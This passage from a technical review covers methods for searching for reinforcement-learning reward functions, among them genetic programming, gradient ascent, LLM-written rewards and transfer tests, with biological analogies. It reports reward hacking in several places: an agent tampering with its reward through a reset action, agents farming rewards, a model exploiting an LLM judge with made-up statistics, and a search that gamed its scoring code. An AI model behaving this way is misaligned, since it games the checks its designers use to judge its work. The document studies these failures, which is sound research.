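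Sorg tested this second point on the board game Othello, with planners that estimated the value of each move from 100 simulated continuations. He compared potential-based rewards with less restricted ones that scored the board using the same 64 features. The less restricted rewards had no advantage when the planner looked 2 moves ahead, but they won more often at 16. At 32 moves, the best rewards of each kind did about equally well. The extra freedom evidently helps in some cases, but the benefit doesn't keep growing as the planner looks further ahead.

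### A better learner can need a different reward

If a reward works by offsetting a limitation, it may do harm once the limitation is gone. Suppose the corridor pays 1 in half of all worlds and only 0.2 in the other half, where going left is better. The two-step planner cannot see the payoff from the entrance in either case, but the three-step planner can. With a discount factor of 0.5, their average fitness per step is:

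| | Fitness-based reward | With 0.3 added for the first step right |
|---|---|---|
| Looks two steps ahead | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Looks three steps ahead | 0.217 | 0.200 |

The addition doubles the weaker planner's fitness but lowers the stronger planner's, because the stronger planner now enters the corridor even when the payoff is poor. The potential used above would help the weaker planner just as much without lowering the stronger one's fitness.

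The fishing experiment shows a similar mismatch. The best reward for a life of 25,000 steps keeps the agent eating worms, and would do so even if the agent lived twice as long. In Sorg's comparison, an agent with the best reward for 26,000 steps started more slowly but had overtaken the agent with the 25,000-step reward by the end of the 26,000 steps. If members of a lineage came to live longer or learn faster, they could likewise be stuck for a while with rewards that suited their ancestors.

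How serious this is depends on the reward. The penalty in the dark room is based on errors in the agent's model, so it would largely disappear if the model were accurate. The bonus for neglected actions would not fade in the same way. If it kept the heavy weight it had when the worms were hidden, an agent that knew exactly where the worm was would probably still make detours to collect the bonus.

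## How reward functions are searched for

Most of the searches described so far scored every reward on a fixed list. This works for short lists, but the list grows very quickly as rewards become more detailed. The Hungry-Thirsty reward consisted of four numbers, so ten possible values for each would give 10,000 candidates. If each number could also differ between the 36 squares of the grid, there would be 144 numbers and 10¹⁴⁴ candidates. No computer could score them all, so a search over more detailed rewards needs a way to choose which ones to try next.

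One way to search for reward functions is to breed new candidates from those that scored well. Another is to calculate which small change to the reward would raise the agent's score. More recently, researchers have asked language models to write and revise reward functions as code.

### Breeding reward programs

Genetic programming treats each reward function as a small program and breeds programs over many generations. Spector (2017) illustrates the idea with formulas in which each operation comes before the things it applies to. A forager's reward might look like this in that notation:

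(− (× 0.5 fed) (× 0.04 thirsty))

Here "fed" and "thirsty" are each 1 or 0, so the agent gains 0.5 for eating and loses 0.04 for being thirsty. Each pair of brackets encloses a branch that the search can cut out and replace. The search runs as follows:

1. Create a population of random programs from a stock of operations, inputs and constants.
2. Give each program to new agents as their reward, let them learn for a lifetime in various worlds, and average their fitness.
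3. Pick parents at random, favouring programs whose agents scored well.
4. Produce offspring. Mutation replaces a branch with a random new one, for example turning (× 0.04 thirsty) into (+ thirsty 0.2). Recombination replaces a branch of one parent with a branch of another.
5. Return to step 2 with the offspring as the new population.

Offspring inherit only program text, not what any agent learned. Most of the computation goes to running the lifetimes in step 2. For a simple textbook problem, Spector lists a population of 1,000 and a limit of 51 generations. A reward search of that size would score up to 51,000 programs, nearly as many as the 54,000 rewards in the Boxes experiment. Breeding therefore does not always take less computation than working through a list, but it can search a far larger space with the same effort because later generations concentrate on variants of programs that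 have already worked.

Niekum applied a system of this kind, PushGP, to the Hungry-Thirsty world. When the programs could also use the agent's coordinates, the search lagged behind the version without them until about the tenth generation, then overtook it and ended with a slightly better reward. The coordinates may have helped the programs express that food and water are always in corners. Niekum also added two or four useless inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4. These slowed the search relatively little, so selection could evidently pick out the inputs that mattered.

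Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, suggest that searching for reward functions might be particularly useful in varied environments, in environments that change over time, and when agents have short lives. W. Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that the improvement was statistically significant but looked slight in an unchanging world, and was larger in changing worlds and for short-lived agents. This fits the idea that rewards make up for a learner's limitations, because an agent with plenty of time in a stable world can learn well even with a mediocre reward. The aim was practical, and in a shorter paper Niekum, Spector and Barto present the method as a promising route to adaptive technologies.

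### Calculating how to improve a reward

Genetic programming uses only the final score from each lifetime. If the experimenter knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour, they can also use calculus to work out how to adjust the reward function's parameters, the numbers in it that can be changed. The gradient gives the direction of change that raises the score fastest.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, applied this to agents that plan a few steps ahead. Standard methods could already estimate how a change in the agent's action probabilities affects its score. The paper added a way to calculate how a reward parameter affects those probabilities by tracing its influence through the planner. This calculation closely resembles planning, so the agent can compute action values and their changes together. The change in an action's value is the change in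 its immediate reward plus the discounted change in the value of the steps planned after it.

The agent starts with the designer's objective as its reward and adjusts the reward at every step of a single life. Sorg and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the reward's parameters settle, typically at a local optimum, which no small change would improve but a large one might. In the three-corridor world, they tested planners that looked 0 to 6 steps ahead. Adjusting the reward helped short-horizon planners but made no visible difference to those that looked 6 steps ahead.

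In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) did the same for an agent that learns instead of planning. The reward changes the agent's action values, which change its policy, which changes its fitness and what it learns next. Their program traces these effects backwards from the last step of a life to the first, then adjusts the reward once and starts a new life. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, the program started from a random reward and needed more than 100 lives to find one almost as good as the best from the exhaustive search. A hundred lives of 70,000 steps total 7 million steps, while giving each of the 3,240 listed rewards just one life of 75,000 steps would take 243 million.

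The method works only if the program knows the agent's learning rule. If the agent never eats during its life, there is no gradient, so the program makes a partly random change. Dabney and Barto also tested a shortcut in a simpler navigation world, using the optimal value function itself as the reward. It did no better than random negative rewards, apparently because the agent stayed in a loop of fairly valuable states instead of going to the goal.

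### Passing a reward's effect through one policy update

Tracing the reward's effect over an agent's whole life takes a lot of computation when the agent is a large neural network that learns over millions of steps. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, trace it through a single policy update instead.

Their agent contains two neural networks. The policy network, with parameters θ (theta), chooses actions. The reward network, with parameters η (eta), produces an intrinsic reward, which the agent adds to the task reward, such as points in a game. The policy learns from the sum, while the reward network learns from the task reward alone. Each round begins with an ordinary policy update:

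θ′ = θ + α ∇J(task + intrinsic)

J is the expected discounted return, ∇J is its gradient with respect to θ, and α is the step size. The intrinsic reward is part of this return, so the new parameters θ′ depend on η. The task return of the updated policy depends on η only through θ′, so the chain rule of calculus gives:

effect of η on task return = (effect of θ′ on task return) × (effect of η on θ′)

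The program then moves η a small step in the direction that raises task return.

Suppose an agent goes left or right once per episode, and going right earns 1 point. It goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At the start θ is 0, so p is 0.5. The intrinsic reward is η for going right and 0 for going left.

- The expected total reward is p(1 + η). Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 + η), which equals 0.25(1 + η) at the start.
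- With a step size of 1, the update gives θ′ = 0.25(1 + η). The effect of η on θ′ is therefore 0.25.
- If η is currently 0, θ′ is 0.25 and the agent now goes right with probability 0.562. The effect of θ′ on this probability, and so on task return, is 0.562 × 0.438, or 0.246.
- The effect of η on task return is 0.246 × 0.25, or about 0.06.

The effect is positive, so the program raises η. If η had been 0.1 instead of 0, the agent would have been about 0.6 percentage points more likely to go right after the update.

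In a real game the program has to estimate these quantities from play. Measuring the updated policy's return would normally require a new episode. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the old episode and reweight each action by how much more or less likely the updated policy is to take it.

The calculation treats the current θ as given, although earlier intrinsic rewards helped produce it. It therefore counts a reward's effect on the next policy update but not on later ones. In the example, a larger η always speeds up the next update, so η would keep growing unless it were limited. Zheng and colleagues keep each intrinsic reward between −1 and 1.

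They compared agents with and without the learned reward on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The learned reward improved performance on all 15, and by more than 10% on nine. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they plotted the best results from a search over its extra settings while the ordinary agent kept its defaults. They did not tune those settings for each of the five simulated robots they also tested, which received their task reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward improved the performance of four robots and worsened that of the fifth, a walker called Ant.

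They also trained the robots' policies on the intrinsic reward alone. Compared with training on both rewards, performance was similar in three cases, worse in one and better in one. The reward network had evidently learned enough about the task to replace the task reward. But it was trained alongside one particular policy, and the experiment did not test whether the finished reward would help a new agent starting from scratch. Zheng and others studied that question in 2020 by learning rewards across whole lifetimes.

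### Language models as reward writers

Gradient methods need a reward that varies smoothly with its parameters, and genetic programming wastes many agent lifetimes testing nonsensical mutations. A language model can instead make sensible changes to a reward written as ordinary code. Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) prompts a language model for several reward functions, trains an agent with each, keeps the reward whose agent did best, and prompts the model for variations on it.

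In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) argue that Eureka is a greedy search, not an evolutionary one, because it discards all candidates except the current best. They are right that Eureka may settle too early on one kind of solution, but their definition of evolutionary search seems too strict. A lineage with a single parent in each generation still has variation, inheritance and selection, although it loses variety very quickly.

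They also object that Eureka needs a fitness function, and that anyone able to write a good one could probably write a good reward as easily. The foraging experiments suggest otherwise, since counting worms worked well as a fitness function but very poorly as a reward. The objection is stronger for tasks like driving, where people recognise good performance but struggle to define it.

REvolve therefore uses human judges. GPT-4 writes the first rewards, and the program divides them among several subpopulations, or islands, which evolve separately except for occasional migration. To produce a new reward, the program picks an island and then one or two parents from it, favouring high scores in both choices. GPT-4 either changes one component of a single parent or combines the best components of two. After an agent has trained with the new reward, people watch pairs of 30- to 40-second video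 clips and choose the better performance. An Elo rating system, like the one used in chess, converts their choices into fitness scores. The new reward joins its island if it scores at least the island's average. The judges also mark what was good or bad about each performance, and GPT-4 receives these comments when it revises the reward.

Hazra and colleagues illustrate recombination with two driving rewards. One parent gives −1 for a collision and the other −100. The child combines the second parent's −100 with the first parent's terms for speed and distance. The larger penalty prevents the other terms from outweighing a crash. With a penalty of only 1, a car that hit something while driving at the ideal speed could still receive a positive reward. The larger penalty is not effectively a hundred times as severe, because the program limits the total reward to between −1 and 1.

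Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on simulated driving, humanoid walking and dexterous manipulation. They report that it considerably outperformed Eureka without using more computation, though it needs people's time.

*Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), or DERL, improves a model that writes rewards instead of improving a population of rewards. It uses reinforcement learning to train the model to assemble rewards from simple building blocks, and scores the model by how well agents perform after training on those rewards. The model's skill at composing rewards is the main thing that carries over from one round to the next.

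### A reward that changes during training

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises a reward while the agent is still learning from it. The agent is a language model learning creative writing or role-play. Responses to these tasks aren't simply right or wrong, so another language model has to judge them. An agent can learn to exploit such a judge, for instance by including made-up statistics that the judge rewards. As responses improve, the judge's scores can also become too similar for the agent to learn much from them.

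The reward in EvoRS is a network of scoring rules plus instructions for combining their scores. Every five training steps, a language model acting as designer examines recent responses and their scores, looks for a fault in the reward and proposes several repairs. The program scores the same recent responses with the current reward and with each proposal. It adopts the proposal that best corrects the fault without worsening scores that were already sound, or keeps the current reward if no proposal improves on it.

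These are the results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, averaged over three judges that took no part in the training:

| Training reward | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Best of four other methods | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS's final reward, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
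| EvoRS without the comparison of proposals | 57.0 | 62.5 |

The final reward did poorly when Li and colleagues used it from the start. In role-play, it left the model slightly worse than before training. A learner can need a different reward as it improves, as in the fishing experiment, and here it improved enough within one training run for this to matter. The useful product of the search was therefore the whole sequence of rewards.

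Comparing the proposals added about three points in role-play but almost nothing in writing, where the designer's suggestions were apparently good enough without it. Unlike the selection in earlier searches, this comparison tests how a proposed reward scores existing responses, not what an agent would learn from it. This avoids a separate training run for each proposal, but a reward that scores existing responses well might still train an agent to behave badly.

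### Habitats: survival without a task

All of these searches use a goal that someone set in advance. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) removes that goal. It maintains a population of reward functions, each paired with a policy that learned from it, and the reward functions compete on how well their policies serve them.

One of their four worlds is a card table with no rules for winning. The agent can hold one card and place others in three slots, and it can draw, play, take back or discard cards. A reward function effectively defines a game, such as putting the cards in ascending order. The other three worlds simulate a pole on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner called Cheetah.

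In each generation, every new reward gets a new policy, which trains from scratch. The program then scores every policy under every reward, including those it never trained on. If F(k, i) is the average score of policy k under reward i, then reward i and its policy survive only if:

F(i, i) = max F(k, i) over all policies k, and F(i, i) > F(random, i)

A reward's own policy must do at least as well on it as any other policy in the population, and better than random actions. These invented scores show how the rule works:

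| | Score under reward A | Score under reward B | Score under reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on A | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Policy trained on B | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Policy trained on C | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Random actions | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Rewards A and C survive, but reward B does not, because the policy trained on C scores 7 on B and the policy trained on B scores only 6. If C were not in the population, B would survive. The comparison with random actions removes rewards that are too hard to learn in the time allowed, along with any that give the same score whatever the agent does.

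Similarly, in one of the card runs, a policy that had learned from a reward called The Composite Arithmetic Solver was also good at several other games. It displaced several specialists, and the population's range of behaviours narrowed until new rewards restored the variety.

Survivors keep their policies unchanged. A language model called the Planner decides how many new rewards to add, picks up to three surviving parents for each and describes the change to make. A second model, the Mutator, writes the code. The Planner can also request a reward with no parents. It receives the full table of scores and a measure of diversity, and is told to explore more boldly when quality is high and diversity is low.

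Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler versions that use the same survival rule. In Independent Generation, the Mutator writes each new reward without seeing any parent. In Direct Mutation, it writes a variation on each survivor, with no Planner. The diversity measure compares the policies' scores across all the rewards in their population, and is zero if every policy has the same pattern of scores. Averaged over the four worlds, final diversity was 0.383 for Habitats, about 1.8 times that of Direct Mutation (0.218) and 2.5 times that of Independent Generation (0.155). The quality measure, which reflects how well policies do on their own rewards relative to others, was 0.853 for Habitats, 0.822 for Direct Mutation and 0.747 for Independent Generation.

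The diversity result is weaker than it appears because only Habitats has a Planner that receives this measure and acts to keep it high. Bolouri and colleagues also note that each method's diversity is measured relative to its own rewards, so the numbers do not share a common scale. By another measure, the final card populations contained an average of 26 distinct behaviours that the agents had actually learned, compared with 23 or 24 for the simpler versions. The difference was larger for Cheetah, with 7 compared with 4.

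A test on ten new card tasks provides a fairer comparison. For each method, the researchers trained a controller to choose among 15 surviving policies at every step, and compared it with an agent trained on the task from scratch for 20,000 episodes. After 10,000 episodes, the controller using Habitats policies won 62% of comparisons, counting ties as half, versus 53% for Direct Mutation and 47% for Independent Generation. With only ten tasks and three runs, the lead over Direct Mutation is less than one task per run.

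Some of the apparent inventiveness also comes from the instructions. Both language models receive a description of the Cheetah world that lists running backward as an example objective. Bolouri and colleagues nonetheless present the most striking result, a Cheetah that learned to gallop backwards, as a behaviour that emerged without a target.

### Which searches are evolutionary

The methods differ as follows in what they change, what they pass on and what decides the outcome:

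| Method | What varies | What is passed on | What selects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Values on a list | Nothing | A fixed fitness score | Lifetimes for every candidate |
| Genetic programming | Program branches | Program text | A fixed fitness score | Lifetimes for every offspring |
| Gradient methods | Reward parameters | The adjusted parameters | Nothing; a calculation sets the direction | One long life, or a series of lives |
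| REvolve | Components of code | Code and judges' comments | Human preferences | A training run per reward, and people's time |
| EvoRS | Scoring rules and how they combine | The current reward and the designer's notes | A comparison on old responses | Repeated diagnosis and scoring |
| Habitats | Reward code | Code, and survivors' policies | Rival policies in the population | A training run per reward, and scoring every pair |

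Gradient methods are not evolutionary in any useful sense, because they adjust a single reward and have no competing variants that reproduce at different rates. Genetic programming is clearly evolutionary, although it is a form of breeding because the experimenter sets the fitness function. REvolve is also evolutionary, since it has a varied population whose better members leave more offspring. The term fits EvoRS less well, because its competing proposals exist only briefly and only one reward is in use at a time.

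Selection can work on mutations that aren't random, so a method that uses a language model can still count as evolutionary, but its results are harder to explain. If a reward is good because the model predicted it would be, the explanation is much the same as for a reward written by a person. Removing selection or inheritance and measuring how much worse the results get can help separate their effects from the model's. In Habitats, letting new rewards inherit from survivors raised diversity by about 0.06, and adding the Planner raised it by a further 0.16, so most of the improvement on this measure came from direction by a language model.

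Habitats is nevertheless closer to a natural population in one respect. In genetic programming, strong rivals can reduce a reward's chance of breeding, but they do not change its fitness score, so all the candidates can be ranked on one scale. In Habitats, whether reward B survives depends on whether a policy like C's is present, and no reward is best in all populations.

This is not quite frequency dependence, because one copy of C has the same effect on B as ten copies. Each policy trains alone, so births and deaths never result from interactions between agents. A policy can displace a rival from the next generation, but it cannot eat the rival's food, get in its way or affect what it learns.

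## Whether a searched reward works outside the conditions that selected it

A reward search tests candidate rewards on particular tasks, with a particular learner and particular random seeds. The reward it selects may work less well when one of these changes, or when the agent gains an option that did not exist during the search.

### Rewards that carried over to new learners

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) extended the 2018 gradient method from a single policy update to whole lifetimes in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* Each lifetime began with a new task and a randomly initialised policy, and lasted 50 to 5,000 episodes, or attempts at the task. The policy learned from the intrinsic reward alone. A network with memory computed that reward from the agent's whole history, and the program adjusted the network to increase the task reward earned over a lifetime. To do this, the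 program traced the intrinsic reward's effect through five policy updates at a time and used a learned estimate of the task reward still to come in that lifetime.

The researchers learned a separate reward for each of four kinds of task:

| Task | What the agent faces | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | An invisible goal that stays put for 200 episodes | Visiting new places until the goal turns up, then returning to it |
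| Random ABC | Three objects whose values stay the same for 50 episodes | Trying A and C, then returning to the better one |
| Key-Box | Three boxes that open only with a key, all in new places each episode | Fetching the key first, then choosing boxes as in Random ABC |
| Non-stationary ABC | Objects A and C, worth 1 and −1, swap values every 250 episodes | Returning to the better object, but less firmly just before a swap |

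In Random ABC, A's value ranges from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5. An agent that always went to C would earn an average of 12.5 over its lifetime. An agent that tried A and C once each and then kept to the better one would earn about 19.2, because the better of the two averages 0.40. The learned reward produced nearly this behaviour and discouraged visits to B throughout.

The comparison agents learned from the task reward, in some cases with a standard bonus for novelty. In Empty Rooms, novelty bonuses kept agents exploring after they had found the goal, while the learned reward stopped encouraging exploration at that point. In Key-Box, agents with only the task reward never learned to open a box. These results are better evidence than the 2010 worm experiment that curiosity can emerge from a search, because in that experiment the researchers themselves supplied the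 term for neglected actions.

Zheng and colleagues then gave the finished Random ABC reward to agents unlike those it was developed with. Some had reversed controls, so "left" moved them right, some had extra diagonal moves, and some learned by Q-learning. The reward helped all of them because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there.

Two rival methods passed on learned behaviour instead of a reward function. One of them, RL², did better than the learned reward when the controls stayed the same, since its agents already knew how to move around. Both rivals did badly when the controls were reversed. This suggests an advantage to inheriting a reward function instead of skills, as the prey in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation do, because the same reward function can still be useful in a body that works differently.

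These tests changed the agent but kept the same room, objects and range of object values. The learned reward depends on these conditions not changing. If B were the best object in a new world, a reward that discouraged every visit to B would probably prevent the agent from discovering this.

### A search over twelve numbers

Chase Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* tests a searched reward on a new task. The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes, and the agents learn with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

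Each candidate reward gives the agent four needs. Seeing a new view relieves one, picking something up relieves another, dropping something relieves the third, and opening or closing a door (or opening a box) relieves the fourth. A need h is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. Three numbers describe each need: its weight w, how much one event relieves it, and how fast it refills. That makes twelve numbers in all. The needs combine into a total drive:

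V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

The reward for a step is V before the step minus V after it, so relieving a need that has a positive weight gives a positive reward. The agent receives this on top of the task reward.

Metoyer compared random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, and gave each 120 candidates. CMA-ES drew ten candidates at a time from a bell-shaped distribution and shifted the distribution towards the best scorers after each round. Metoyer used each candidate to train new agents on two tasks, with three random seeds per task, which took 1,440 training runs. Testing the best three candidates from each search on another ten seeds per task brought the total to 1,560. The score was the average success rate throughout training, so both fast learning and eventual success raised it.

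The final test used 20 new runs per task for each reward. It included KeyCorridor, a task that neither search had used, in which the agent has to fetch a key from a side room, unlock a door and pick up a ball:

| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridor (new) | KeyCorridor runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
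| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-wired needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

On the new task, the CMA-ES reward did better than no added reward, the novelty bonus and the random-search reward in three comparisons that Metoyer had preregistered. But only 4 of its 20 runs solved the task, meaning they had a success rate of at least 90% at the end of training.

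The hand-wired reward, which solved KeyCorridor every time, comes from Metoyer's previous paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026). It had an unfair advantage on KeyCorridor because it rewarded only picking up keys and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where it rewarded any pickup and opening any door, it did much worse than the searched reward. Its success on KeyCorridor therefore shows that knowing the task in advance helps, more than it shows that searching is generally weak.

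The difference may also come from how the CMA-ES reward function handles doors. It rewards only the first door the agent opens or closes in an episode, because the need this satisfies never refills. KeyCorridor has several doors, so the agent may collect this reward before it reaches the locked one. Metoyer offers this as an untested explanation.

### Why the best search scores fell

The three best CMA-ES candidates scored 0.707, 0.692 and 0.676 during the search, but 0.587, 0.596 and 0.497 on ten fresh seeds per task.

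A drop like this is common when one picks the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose 120 candidates were equally good and luck moved their scores up or down with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top score would be about 0.26 too high on average, because the winner would be the luckiest candidate. Its score would fall back on new seeds because its luck would not carry over. This effect, called the winner's curse, grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of seeds per candidate.

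Selecting the highest of many noisy scores cannot be the whole explanation, because the top three random-search candidates were also selected this way, from 120 scores, and all three rose, from 0.610, 0.584 and 0.510 to 0.632, 0.626 and 0.619. The seeds may also have differed in difficulty. Candidates in the same CMA-ES round shared seeds, and two of the three CMA-ES finalists came from one round, so an easy set of seeds could have raised both their scores.

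Retesting changed which CMA-ES candidate won and put all three random-search finalists ahead of all three CMA-ES finalists. Without the retest, CMA-ES would have seemed clearly better on the training tasks.

### Rewards that change with age

Searching with a single seed makes this problem worse. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for rewards that change as the agent gets older:

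r(t) = task reward + 0.003 × [α(t) × agency + β(t) × novelty + γ(t) × reactivity]

Agency rewards the agent whenever its action changes its position, its direction or what it is carrying. Novelty gives a larger reward for states the agent has rarely visited, and reactivity gives a larger reward the closer the agent is to the goal. The three are loosely modelled on what motivates newborns, older infants and adolescents. Here γ(t) is a weight, not the discount factor. The search set each weight at five points in training and interpolated linearly between them, so a schedule consists of 15 numbers. Each schedule is fixed before the agent starts learning, whereas EvoRS revises a reward in response to the agent's progress.

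Four evolutionary algorithms each ran for 15 generations of 12 schedules, training every candidate with the same seed. The best schedule from each then trained agents with ten seeds, one of which was the seed used in the search. These are the average scores:

| Schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor (easier version) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
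| DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| By hand: agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| By hand: the reverse order | 0 | 0.628 |
| By hand: equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |

The gains on DoorKey are small compared with the variation between runs. On KeyCorridor, the DE and L-SHADE schedules scored zero on seven of the ten seeds, although they were the best the search found. The best search score on that task appeared in the first, random generation and never improved. Mutation and inheritance therefore contributed nothing to that score, and the CMA-ES schedule's small lead is not evidence that evolution helped.

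All the evolved schedules put most weight on novelty at the start, whereas the human sequence starts with agency. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba suggests that what is best for a computer may differ from what is best in biology, but warns that the model is very simplified. The hand-written schedules may have failed simply because agency and reactivity give reward at every step until the episode ends, so an agent can collect both rewards by moving about near the goal without finishing.

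### A free reset

Metoyer also retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward after changing an action that normally did nothing so that it set all four needs to zero. This option had not existed during the search. Using it is a form of reward tampering, because the agent changes the information its reward depends on instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

The average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4. Agents without any added reward had averaged 0.286 on this task in the earlier test, so the searched reward was apparently now worse than adding no reward.

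The reward formula shows why resetting pays. The four weights are 0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406, and every need starts at 0.5, so the drive at the start is:

V = 0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.64

A reset takes V to zero and therefore immediately gives the agent a reward of 0.64. The task reward is at most 1, and the agent gets it only after finding the key, unlocking the door and reaching the goal.

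Even so, an agent can earn more reward by completing the task than by giving up on it. Over an episode, the intermediate changes in the drive V cancel, much as potentials do in reward shaping, so the undiscounted reward from the needs equals V at the start minus V at the end. Since V cannot fall below zero, the needs can contribute at most 0.64 in total, however often the agent resets them. An agent that reset its needs once and then reached the goal, taking 18 steps in all, would earn about 1.46 after discounting.

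Metoyer had proved a similar limit for the hand-wired reward and checked that solving the task was worth more than the limit on each of 200 DoorKey layouts. Even so, PPO solved DoorKey in only 2 of 80 runs with a reset, compared with 71 of 80 without one.

A likely reason is that the reset removes the reward's guidance. Once the needs are at zero, picking up the key and opening the door earn no reward, and with the CMA-ES reward those needs do not grow back during the episode. Late in training the agents pressed reset on about 8% of steps, below the 14% expected from choosing randomly among seven actions. That is about once every 13 steps, and an unskilled agent usually takes longer than that to reach the key. Even without pressing the button compulsively, the agents pressed it often enough to erase the rewards that would have taught them the task.

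Penalizing each press can prevent this. With the hand-wired reward, a penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3 of 20. But the designer has to know which action to penalize.

### Mismatch in animals

Biologists call a similar problem evolutionary mismatch, which *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes as an environment changing faster than inherited traits can adjust. The human liking for sugar is probably one case, now that sugar is cheap. When an animal comes to prefer an option that is worse for it than another available one, biologists call it an ecological trap.

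Garlic mustard, a European plant now common in North American forests, is a trap for the falcate orangetip butterfly. *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* (Thiemann and Cipollini, 2025) reports that searches for eggs in an Ohio forest showed the butterflies strongly preferred to lay on garlic mustard by late April. In the laboratory, about 80% of caterpillars survived for two weeks on the native host plant, but none survived that long on garlic mustard.

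A butterfly cannot easily learn to avoid this mistake, because she lives only about a week and does not see her caterpillars starve. The MiniGrid agents had two million steps to learn from and still received the task reward, but most failed. Feedback is evidently not enough if the learner seldom reaches the outcome it needs to learn about.

The butterfly also differs from those agents in that she does not tamper with anything. A new plant triggers a preference that works as it always did. Rats with electrodes in the brain's reward pathways are a closer parallel to the agents. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* cites experiments in which rats chose to stimulate themselves instead of eating, to the point of starvation. In its own experiment, rats that received continuous stimulation they did not control lost some weight at first but then recovered.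 The danger may therefore lie more in the rat's ability to pursue the signal directly than in the signal itself.

A mismatch can also develop because the animal changes. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, bred spider mites on tomato plants for ten generations, selecting some lines for choosing tomato over cucumber. By the end, the mites had evolved to reproduce better on tomato, but they still preferred cucumber. Similarly, a reward can stop suiting a learner that has improved.

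Selection can reduce a mismatch once a population has met the new conditions. Thiemann and Cipollini describe a related butterfly whose caterpillars do better on garlic mustard where the plant has long been present, although most still die. But adapting to new conditions can make a population more vulnerable when those conditions end. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* (Singer and Parmesan, 2019) describes a butterfly population in Nevada that switched to an introduced weed, on which its caterpillars survived better. By 2005 the population depended on the weed completely. In 2008 a change in land management put the weed out of reach, and the population died out even though its old host plant was still growing there.

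A reward taken from a finished search stays the same until someone searches again, whereas a wild population continues to undergo selection after conditions change, and its survivors may eventually adapt.

### What more varied training could fix

Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits, such as the reset, in the environments used for selection. His reward formula shows why this could help. Consider a reward function with a weight of 0.4 on pickups, 0.4 on doors and zero on the other two needs. A reset at the start gives a reward of 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. Now change the weight on drops to −1, and suppose nothing relieves or refills that need, so that only a reset can change it. Without a reset action, the two reward functions give identical rewards in every training run, so no search could tell them apart. With a reset action, the second function gives −0.05 for the first press instead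 of 0.2. Only a search that includes the reset can select for this difference, though it is untested whether such a small penalty would be enough to protect learning.

The exploit also has to be common enough in training for the search to select against it. Suppose a protected reward scores 0.05 less in ordinary worlds but prevents the 0.69 loss that the reset caused. A search that averages over all worlds will select it only if more than about 7% of them contain a reset. Evolution has the same limitation, since a defence that reduces fitness in ordinary conditions may not be selected if the danger is rare.

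Metoyer also recommends more varied tasks, for example with several doors. That might favour a door need that refills, which could help on KeyCorridor. But refilling needs also let the agent farm rewards by repeating a rewarded event for its own sake. With the hand-wired reward on DoorKey, no agents did this persistently when needs refilled over 160 steps. When needs refilled over 30 steps, agents in 18 of 20 runs kept dropping the key and picking it up again. A wider search would have to include tasks that expose both problems, and each new task would add 720 training runs to a search of this size.

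A varied set of training tasks can't cover goals that nobody anticipated. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for agents trained to adapt to new goals, it remains hard to anticipate every goal they might later face, even as training environments become easier to generate. A review, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), warns that what an agent has learned from one range of tasks can hinder it on tasks outside that range.

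More environments also do not help if the search can exploit its scoring. *DualEvolve* (2026) reports an evolutionary search for better recommendation systems in which 25 of 28 mechanisms used shortcuts. The winner scored 1.70 on a scale with a theoretical maximum of 1. A second search with the same access to information about the scoring used no shortcuts, so such access does not always lead to them. The paper's remedy is to keep the scoring code where the search cannot edit it.

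## Rewards inherited in populations that are born, learn and die

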